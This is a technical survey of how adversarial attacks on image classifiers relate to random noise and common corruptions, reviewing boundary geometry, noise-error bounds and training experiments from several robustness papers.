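In the four-pixel example, the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. Their absolute values sum to 8, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 4.24. With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore lowers the score by 0.8, while random signs typically change it by 0.42, so the FGSM change is about 1.9 times as large. The label changes if the score falls by more than 0.5, which happens for 2 of the 16 possible sign patterns. With only four pixels, random noise therefore has a fair chance of changing the label.

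When an image has many pixels, random noise is very unlikely to shift a linear model's output as much as an FGSM step that changes each pixel by the same amount. If all the weights have the same size, the FGSM shift is $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the shift from random signs, where $n$ is the number of input values. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the shift from random signs would have to be 5.5 standard deviations from its average to reach even a tenth of the FGSM shift, and the chance of that is less than one in 50 million.

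Equal weights give the largest ratio, while a classifier that uses a single pixel has a ratio of 1 because there is no noise from other pixels to cancel. For weights drawn at random, the ratio approaches $0.80\sqrt n$, or about 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for the larger images. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that the same ratio, up to constant factors, determines how much larger uniform noise must be than the smallest successful L∞ attack before it causes errors at a given low rate.

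The ratio compares an attack with noise and doesn't measure how fragile a classifier is overall. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged their digits, the attack needed the same change per pixel, but its Euclidean length rose almost sevenfold. A linear classifier's tolerance of Gaussian noise is proportional to that length, so the tolerance rose by the same factor.

### Both tests in one unit

Attack budgets usually limit the largest change to any pixel, while noise settings give a standard deviation, so we need a common measure such as the L2 norm to compare them. For an image with $n$ input values, an FGSM step has an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and Gaussian noise typically has one of about $\sigma\sqrt n$. The table gives values for CIFAR-10 before clipping. Its last column assumes a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size and whose weight vector has an L2 norm of 1.

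| Change to the image | Largest change to a value | L2 length | Typical shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Random signs, ±8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Uniform noise, up to 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.04 (severity 1) | about 0.15 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 (severity 5) | about 0.37 | 5.54 | 0.10 |

Gaussian noise at severity 5 is more than three times as long as the FGSM step, and its largest change to a single value is over ten times the attack's limit. Yet the noise typically shifts the score only a seventeenth as far as the FGSM step does.

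Real networks behave in a similar way. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0% under PGD, but it kept 76.19% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 0.08 per value and 47.07% under noise of up to 0.12. Noise of up to 0.12 has a typical length of 3.8, whereas the attack's changes were at most 1.74 long if it used the budget of 8/255 that the paper gives for training.

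A large vision transformer in the same benchmark performed much better in noise, keeping 88.07% of its correct answers at 0.12, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Random directions and curved boundaries

Deep networks are not linear, so the square root of $n$ might not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out when it does. They start with an image at Euclidean distance $r$ from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. An attacker can reach the boundary with a change of length $r$ by moving the image straight towards it. For comparison, they move the image in a random direction until the answer changes.

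If the boundary is flat, only movement perpendicular to it brings the image closer. In $n$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt n$ of the length of a random step is perpendicular to the boundary, so an image at distance $r$ from the boundary has to travel about $\sqrt n\,r$ in a random direction to reach it.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of noise and attack, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks $k$ patterns, and the attacker then looks for the smallest combination of them that changes the answer. The random patterns together capture about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the perpendicular direction, so the smallest successful change has a length of about $\sqrt{n/k}\,r$. Setting $k=n$ gives the ordinary attack, and $k=1$ gives pure noise. Their first theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers. With high probability, the length $r_k$ of the smallest successful combination satisfies

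$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac nk}\;r\;\le\; r_k\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac nk}\;r,$$

where $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $k$ and on how high the probability must be, but not on $n$. In the example that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $k$ is at least 250. For a single random direction, the same formulas only place the distance between $0.31\sqrt n\,r$ and $33\sqrt n\,r$. Such a wide range is unavoidable to some extent, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

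Even limited control over the direction of a change helps an attacker a lot. An attacker who can only combine about 31 random patterns, or 1% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, needs a change ten times as long as the full attack. Pure noise would need to be about 55 times as long.

The second theorem extends the result to curved boundaries. It measures curvature by fitting the largest possible ball against the boundary, on either side, at the point where the boundary bends most sharply. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of that ball, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem requires

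$$\kappa\, r\;\le\;\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac kn .$$

The factor $k/n$ comes from the distance the image moves. A boundary with curvature $\kappa$ bends away from its tangent by roughly $\kappa t^2/2$ over a distance $t$. Semi-random noise moves the image about $\sqrt{n/k}\,r$, and over that distance the boundary bends by about $\kappa r^2 n/(2k)$. Treating the boundary as flat works only if this bend is small compared with $r$, so $\kappa r$ must be small compared with $k/n$. When this condition holds for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter, the bounds for linear classifiers loosen only slightly, by factors of 0.875 and 1.45.

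This condition is hard to meet with pure noise. On CIFAR-10, the ball's radius would have to be at least 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary, and larger still once $\zeta_2$ is included.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on LeNet, a small network trained once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the smallest successful change overall and the smallest within a random subspace. They divided the second length by the first, then by the predicted $\sqrt{n/k}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.01 when the subspace had a quarter of the dimensions, and between 1.04 and 1.10 when it had a hundredth.

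These matches are close, but they do not cover pure noise, which requires the flattest boundary. For pure noise, the paper shows a picture of a cauliflower that VGG-F misclassified as an artichoke. The random noise needed to cause the error was plainly visible, while a change chosen from ten random patterns was much harder to see. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ either, because it is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met.

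In another demonstration, the attacker could build the pattern only from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in various sizes and positions. The best combination was invisible to the eye, and the network labelled the picture "pineapple".

### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry works in reverse. Given how often a classifier fails in noise, Ford and colleagues calculated how close its nearest error should be. Suppose that the error set is everything beyond a flat boundary at distance $d$ from a clean image. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, so its component towards the boundary is $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. A noisy copy is an error if $\sigma z>d$. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of $z$, the error rate is

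$$\mu=\mathbb P(\sigma z>d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Their example has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but the typical distance to the noisy images does. In three dimensions it is 0.17, so the noisy images are closer than the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 it is 5.54, about 24 times as far away as the nearest error.

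The relation also gives the smallest successful FGSM step. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, it is $d/\sqrt n$.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | FGSM budget needed on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.6/255 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.4/255 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 2.2/255 |

A classifier that misclassifies one in a million noisy copies is only about twice as far from its nearest error as one that misclassifies one in a hundred. To withstand FGSM at 8/255, this linear classifier would need an error rate on noisy copies below $10^{-67}$, which is too low for any test to measure.

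Deep networks followed the relation fairly well. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on Gaussian noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In plots of medians over groups of 50 images, most points lay close to the straight line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The true distances could be shorter, because PGD may miss the nearest error. The search also stopped at a distance of 1.

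The match is rougher for individual images. The predictions below apply the formula to error rates that Ford and colleagues report.

| Image | σ | Share of noisy copies that were errors | Predicted distance | Distance found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 |

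(Their caption gives the prediction for "frog" as 0.081, which does not follow from the error rate they give.) The panda is harder to explain than the table suggests. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the network is that unreliable on noisy copies of this picture, or the region labelled "indri" is not shaped like a half-space. The panda's rate for "miniature poodle" does not show which is true.

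Ford and colleagues also averaged many noisy copies of an image that the network had misclassified. The noise in irrelevant directions cancelled out, and the network misclassified the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image. Single noisy copies at σ = 0.05 lie about 2.8 away. The misclassified copies therefore share a component that points towards the decision boundary, and averaging them recovers a small adversarial change without using a gradient.

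*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) did the calculation the other way on MNIST, using a linear view of adversarial examples to estimate the error rate under Gaussian noise. It reports that the estimates followed the measured rates as the noise grew, but did not match them exactly.

### A bound for any classifier

The half-space relation depends on a nearly flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem from 1975, does not. It says that if a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most

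$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

whatever the shape of the error set. Only a half-space reaches this limit. Any other error set with the same probability lies closer to the typical noisy copy. If 1% of copies are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, for every possible classifier.

The formula is the same as before, but the distance is now measured from the noisy image, and the theorem does not limit the distance from the clean one. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has an average length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate under this noise would be about 1%. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. This boundary curves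 all the way around the image, so it is far from meeting the condition of Fawzi and colleagues. Experiments are needed to show that real networks are not like this.

Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to the limit by running 200 steps of PGD on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five networks were near it. On noisy images, a network's errors can therefore be much farther away only if it makes fewer of them.

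A similar theorem does cover clean inputs for some artificial data. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies data points on a high-dimensional sphere and proves that, for any model, the error rate on ordinary test points limits their average distance to the nearest error. Three trained networks with very different designs showed a similar relation. The proof requires the exact distribution of the data, which nobody knows for photographs.

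### Whether attacks and noise find the same errors

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) also treats them as two ways of measuring one quantity, the probability $p$ that the classifier's answer stays the same in Gaussian noise. According to that paper, an adversarial test checks only whether $p$ is below 1. This ignores distance. Gaussian noise can in principle reach any point, so $p$ is below 1 for almost any real classifier, however far away its errors are. The half-space relation is more informative because it converts $p$ into a distance.

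The adversarially trained MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is a clear exception. It resists small L∞ changes well. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network on several kinds of random distortion.

| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
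| Pepper noise, 20% | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to 0 or 1 erases any change smaller than about 0.5. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.3 then has no effect. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has the same Euclidean length, 8.4, but it can change individual pixels by more than 0.3. It pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, which would flip roughly 37 of the 784 pixels in an all-black image. Rounding also cannot undo pepper noise, which replaces pixels outright.

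This counts against the broader claim that the two kinds of robustness rise together, but it does not contradict the isoperimetric inequality, which concerns L2 distances. A network can be robust in the L∞ norm and still be fooled by a large change to a few pixels, which is small in the L2 norm. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to a breakdown of near-linearity, and thresholding a pixel is a highly nonlinear operation. Thresholding is much less useful for colour photographs because they contain many intermediate values.

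Fog and changes in contrast are a wider problem for the claim because they are not isotropic noise. The cancelling argument holds only if each pixel changes independently, and fog brightens whole regions together. Franceschi and colleagues analyze Gaussian noise whose pixels are correlated. If the noise spreads its variance evenly over all directions, it must be about $\sqrt n$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. If all the variance lies along the one direction that matters to the classifier, that ratio falls to about 1.

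Brightening an image uniformly by adding $c$ to every pixel shifts a linear classifier's score by $c\sum_i w_i$. This does as much damage as FGSM with ε = $c$ if all the weights have the same sign and the shift pushes the score the wrong way, but none if the positive and negative weights cancel out. The change has the same length in both cases, so an error rate in Gaussian noise cannot predict its effect. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did worse than the ordinary one in fog and at low contrast.

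## Whether training against one kind of distortion protects against the other

If noise and attacks expose the same errors, training a network on either should help it with the other. In most experiments, training on attacked images does help with noise, but it makes networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. Training on noisy images helps only against attacks that make very small changes to the image.

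### The noise-training control

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced training on FGSM images in 2014, they also ran a control to test whether random changes would work as well. They trained one maxout network on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They then attacked both networks with FGSM.

| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
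|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The first control network trained on digits with changes the same size as FGSM's but with random signs. It still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. Random changes mostly cancel out, so many noisy digits are no harder for the network to classify than clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues describe FGSM training as a search through the possible noisy images for those that are hardest for the network to classify.

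With an ε as large as 0.25, the control could easily have missed a small benefit. Even if noise training had doubled the distance from each image to its nearest error, nearly all of those errors could still have been within the attack's range.

### A test in both directions

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained some networks on everyday distortions and others on attacks, then tested every network on both. They used ImageNet photographs from five broad classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish), with 10,000 images in each. The main results are for ResNet-18, and ResNet-50 led to the same conclusions.

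They thought that ImageNet-C gave too much weight to noise and blur, so they built their own set of distortions. They started with 17 and dropped JPEG compression and quantisation (rounding pixel values), which barely affected an ordinary network. They also found that training on any one type of noise protected against the other types, and that the same was true of blur, so they kept only one type of noise and one type of blur. That left ten distortions, including geometric changes such as rotation. The strength of each ranged from the point where an ordinary network began to make more errors to the point where people found the picture visibly disturbed.

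Their score for a distortion φ is the network's accuracy on distorted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones:

$$R_\phi=\frac{A_\phi}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the distortion does not reduce accuracy. The ordinary network classified 83% of clean images correctly, so its score of 0.81 under Gaussian noise corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%.

For both training and testing, they drew ε at random for each attacked image, from 0.01 to 0.1 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1 (about 1.3/255 to 12.8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1). The first two columns of scores below are for white-box attacks, and the third is for FGSM images made with a different network, a VGG.

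| Training | FGSM | PGD | FGSM images from VGG | Mean over ten distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| All ten distortions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| FGSM images | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PGD images | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Training on all ten distortions nearly eliminated the harm they did but left the white-box FGSM score at 0.02. Guessing among five equal classes would score about 0.24, so the attack still made almost all of this network's answers wrong. The training did not help against the weaker VGG images either.

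Training on distortions helped slightly with unfamiliar ones. When Laugros and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of the training and used the other nine distortions, the network scored 0.83 on that noise, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network.

FGSM training raised the FGSM score to 0.62 but the PGD score only to 0.27, a gap that may partly reflect gradient masking. Both scores are upper bounds. The PGD bound is looser than necessary because the attack started from the original image and took $n$ steps of $\varepsilon/n$, so a pixel that first moved the wrong way could not reach the opposite limit.

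### What the flat average hides

The scores that Laugros and colleagues report for each distortion suggest that robustness to attacks and robustness to the ten distortions are not independent. They concluded that the two are independent because the mean score over all ten was 0.85 with or without attack training.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
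| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Electrical interference | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

FGSM training raised three of these scores by a total of 0.31 and lowered six others by the same total. Scores for noise and blur improved considerably, while those for contrast and brightness got worse, and PGD training produced the same pattern. If robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions were independent, attack training would have left each score roughly unchanged.

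The average is flat only because of the choice of distortions. If noise counted three times and blur four times in the scores above, as they do in ImageNet-C, the mean would rise from 0.83 with ordinary training to 0.87 with FGSM training and 0.88 with PGD training. (This assumes that the other noises and blurs would respond in the same way, which is plausible given how well protection carried over within each group.)

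### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10-C

Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on a set weighted towards noise and blur. They compared it with an ordinary network and one they had trained on images with added Gaussian noise, drawing the noise's standard deviation for each image from between 0 and 0.1.

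| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Contrast, severity 5 only | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4.6 points, even though accuracy on severe contrast fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Most of the gain came from the three noise types. Without them, average accuracy rose by about one point, and without frosted-glass blur as well, it fell by 1.5 points.

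Noise training had an even more uneven effect. It beat adversarial training on shot noise but left the network correct on fewer than one in five images at the most severe contrast setting. Noise training also lowered the accuracy of an Inception v3 on ImageNet, from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under contrast changes. Noise mostly alters fine detail, while fog and contrast changes alter the broad shading of a picture, which may explain why the same training can help with one and hurt with the other.

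Training on noise did not fully protect against the same noise either. A network trained on noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Why one paper says "independent" and the other "closely related"

In both papers, training on attacks makes classifiers more robust to noise and some blur but less robust to changes in contrast and brightness. The papers' averages differ mainly because Ford and colleagues used a benchmark with many noises and blurs, while Laugros and colleagues counted each of those groups once and added geometric changes such as rotation.

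The two studies also use different measures. Ford and colleagues report plain accuracy, which falls if a network gets worse on clean images. Laugros and colleagues divide accuracy on distorted images by accuracy on clean ones, so a network that lost ten points on every kind of image, including clean ones, would score about the same. They give clean accuracy only for the ordinary network, so readers cannot convert the attack-trained networks' scores into plain accuracy.

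The claims also differ in scope. Ford and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness closely related, but they argue from the geometry of Gaussian noise, not from corruptions in general. The increase from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise supports their claim, though "closely related" is too strong for fog. Laugros and colleagues ask whether a network that resists attacks is also better in general at handling distorted pictures. The unchanged average over ten very different distortions is evidence against that, but the scores for individual distortions contradict calling the two kinds of robustness "independent."

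The papers seem to disagree more directly about whether noise training helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. In the other study, the network trained on all ten distortions scored 0.96 on images with Gaussian noise but gained nothing against attacks. The size of the attack budget may explain part of the difference, because a white-box attack of up to 12.8/255 can reduce almost any network's accuracy to zero, which would hide a modest gain. But it cannot explain why the network did not improve against the VGG images, on which the ordinary network still scored 0.68. The training also differed, since Gaussian noise was only one of the ten distortions.

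### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues proposed using the link with noise to test defences against adversarial attacks. Many published defences had only masked their gradients, and later attacks broke them. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues tested several of these broken defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, a learned denoiser, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy in the noise, whereas training a network on noise did.

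The check relies on the half-space relation. If a network misclassifies 10% of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary would lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image. A defence that doubled this distance would cut the error rate to about 0.5%. If the error rate stays at 10%, the boundary has probably not moved, even if the network does better against the attack.

The check can wrongly count against a defence that works. It would have done so for the adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier, which performed worse than an ordinary network on noisy images.

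A defence can also pass the check without being robust, so passing is only weak evidence that it works. A network trained on noise will do well in noise by design, and the large vision transformer in PRBench did well on noise but not against AutoAttack. Ford and colleagues chose defences they already knew had failed, so their results show that the check would have caught those failures but give little indication of how often a defence that passes will hold up against a strong attack. Failing the check is still a good reason to look harder at a defence.

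Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Researchers soon bypassed this defence, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made predictions much steadier under ordinary disturbances.

They measured this with a companion to ImageNet-C called ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences of slightly changing pictures. A photograph might slide sideways one pixel at a time, tilt or gradually brighten. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the network changes its answer:

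$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

On Tiny ImageNet-P, a version of ImageNet-P with smaller pictures, adversarial logit pairing reduced the average flip probability of a ResNet-50 by 41%. The improvement covered noise, blur, weather and digital changes. For noise, flips are counted by comparing each frame with the clean first frame rather than the previous one.

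Flip probability is calculated without the correct label, so a network that always answered "dog" would have a perfect score of zero. The 41% reduction is therefore evidence of stability but not of greater accuracy. Even so, better behaviour under noise does not prove that a defence works, because this method produced a large gain in stability but gave little protection against determined attackers.

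### Adversarial training with a smaller budget

Results on larger photographs initially looked worse for adversarial training. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested published networks on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 29.1% for an adversarially trained one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 45.0% and 35.0%. Accuracy again fell most on the fog and contrast corruptions.

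Much of this loss reflects lower accuracy in general. In the same paper, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, and the ordinary one 75.2%. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, as Laugros and colleagues do, gives about 0.48 for the adversarially trained network and 0.52 for the ordinary one. The ten-point drop is a small decline on that scale, though a user who needs correct answers would still be worse off.

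Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced the conflicting results to the perturbation budget used in training. Earlier studies had tested published robust networks without adjusting this budget, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lowers clean accuracy. Kireev et al. trained ResNet-18 networks at many budgets and chose the best. They used a single gradient step at small budgets, where it works about as well as PGD.

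| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| FGSM, best L∞ budget | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| One step, best L2 budget | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

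Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 worked best with an L∞ budget of 1/255, which improved accuracy under corruption by eight points. With a budget of 8/255, that accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below that of the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues had found a gain of 4.6 points with a published network trained at a similar strength. Kireev and colleagues attribute such differences to their own smaller network and different training settings.

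The best training budget for corruptions is therefore a poor choice for resisting attacks at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues note that protection against attacks does not extend much beyond the training budget, yet training with an L2 budget of 0.1 helped with corruptions whose L2 norm was at least ten times that size. A developer who wants both kinds of robustness has to compromise, because training with the larger budget needed to resist these attacks lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

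The gain is convincing on CIFAR-10 but very small on ImageNet-100 (0.2 points for L∞ and 0.9 for L2). Kireev and colleagues tuned the budget on the same 15 corruptions they used for the final scores, but they report that tuning on the separate validation corruptions gave the same results, which answers the main worry about that choice. Performance on fog and contrast still got worse with every method, even though L2 training improved the average for each of the four groups of corruptions.

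### Overfitting to one strength of noise

The last two rows of the table differ only in the noise training, but their results are 4.5 points apart on CIFAR-10-C and 8.5 points apart on ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues found that a network can overfit to the strength of the noise it trains on. When a network was trained with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every image, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that strength and rose in both weaker and stronger noise.

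Gaussian noise of a single strength moves an image by nearly the same distance every time, so the noisy training images lie on a thin shell around the clean image. Low loss on the shell does not guarantee low loss inside it. Mixing in clean images also gives the network examples from the centre. Adversarial training did not have this problem. Kireev and colleagues point out that it aims to reduce the worst loss anywhere within the perturbation budget.

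Adversarial training can also improve methods designed for corruptions. AugMix, which trains networks on random mixtures of image edits and penalizes inconsistent predictions, reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues combined it with a one-step attack that also disturbs the network's internal activations, and accuracy rose to 89.6% and 61.1%. These modest gains suggest that the network learns something from attacked images that it does not learn from the edits.

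### Noise that a second network learns

Rusak and colleagues developed adversarial noise training as a middle ground between random noise and attacks. A small second network turns random numbers into noise and learns to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible, while the classifier learns to withstand that noise. The noise has a fixed L2 length, and in the basic version every pixel changes independently. The second network can therefore control the distribution of the noise but cannot fit a pattern to a particular photograph, whereas an attack like FGSM can.

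They first showed that training with plain Gaussian noise works better than earlier studies suggested, if half of each batch stays clean and the noise has the right strength. The table compares both methods with ordinary and adversarial training for a ResNet-50. Noise tolerance is the median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error, and the attack limit is ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step between pixel values in an 8-bit image.

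| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noises | Noise tolerance | Accuracy under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 39.0 | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 47.1% | 74.8 | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 51.1% | 47.7% | 136.7 | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 29.1% | 32.0% | not given | 58.5% |

Both kinds of noise training helped with corruptions other than noise, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's 76.1%. A variant that lets neighbouring pixels vary together did better on snow, which resembles the noise it learned.

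Noise training also gave some protection against attacks, unlike in the 2014 control. The perturbation budget here is tiny, though, and a gain of this size would probably disappear at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training protected the network far better, even at a quarter of a brightness step.

These figures also show limits to the half-space relation, under which noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error grow together. Gaussian training nearly doubled the tolerance of noise and raised accuracy under attack by ten points. Learned noise nearly doubled the tolerance again but raised accuracy under attack by only half a point, apparently because it did little to move the network's closest errors farther away.

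Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes helped with elastic distortion and JPEG damage. Rusak and colleagues noted that this conflicted with their own results on the full ImageNet, where they saw slight declines on both. According to Kireev and colleagues, however, Kang and colleagues had optimised their distortions to fool the network. The two results can both be right, because resisting an elastic attack is a different test from recognising a randomly stretched picture.

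### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made corruption training more effective but has not settled how far it protects against attacks. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) repairs a trained network using class activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that contribute most to an answer. Corruption often shifts or breaks up these regions. *AR2* trains the network to use the same regions in a corrupted picture as the original network used in the clean one, then fine-tunes it on both kinds of picture to restore accuracy.

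AR2 lowered the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C from 94.2 to 30.4, compared with 42.5 for AugMix. But AR2 makes a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions and trains it on that corruption at severity 3, so the 30.4 combines results from 15 specialized networks, whereas AugMix produces one network for all corruptions. A camera system using AR2 would need to detect which corruption was present, or use one specialized network in all conditions.

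The paper reports that repairing a model for one corruption rarely harms its performance on the others. Ford and colleagues, however, saw performance on the contrast corruption collapse after noise training. The clean images the paper uses in fine-tuning may help to prevent such damage. None of its four research questions concerns attacks, so its low corruption errors are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

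*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) tests whether adversarial training designed to make networks similarly robust for every class also does so under corruptions. Four such training methods, applied to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, had average accuracies between 70.9% and 75.7% under Gaussian noise, but only 49.3% to 54.7% on the worst class. The paper's proposed method had the highest worst-class accuracy, ahead of the next best by 0.9 points under noise and 1.8 points when the colour channels changed.

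Those margins are small, but they suggest some of the evenness carries over. The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training itself helped or hurt performance in noise. The worst-class figures are a useful addition to the older studies, whose averages could hide a class the network gets wrong half the time.

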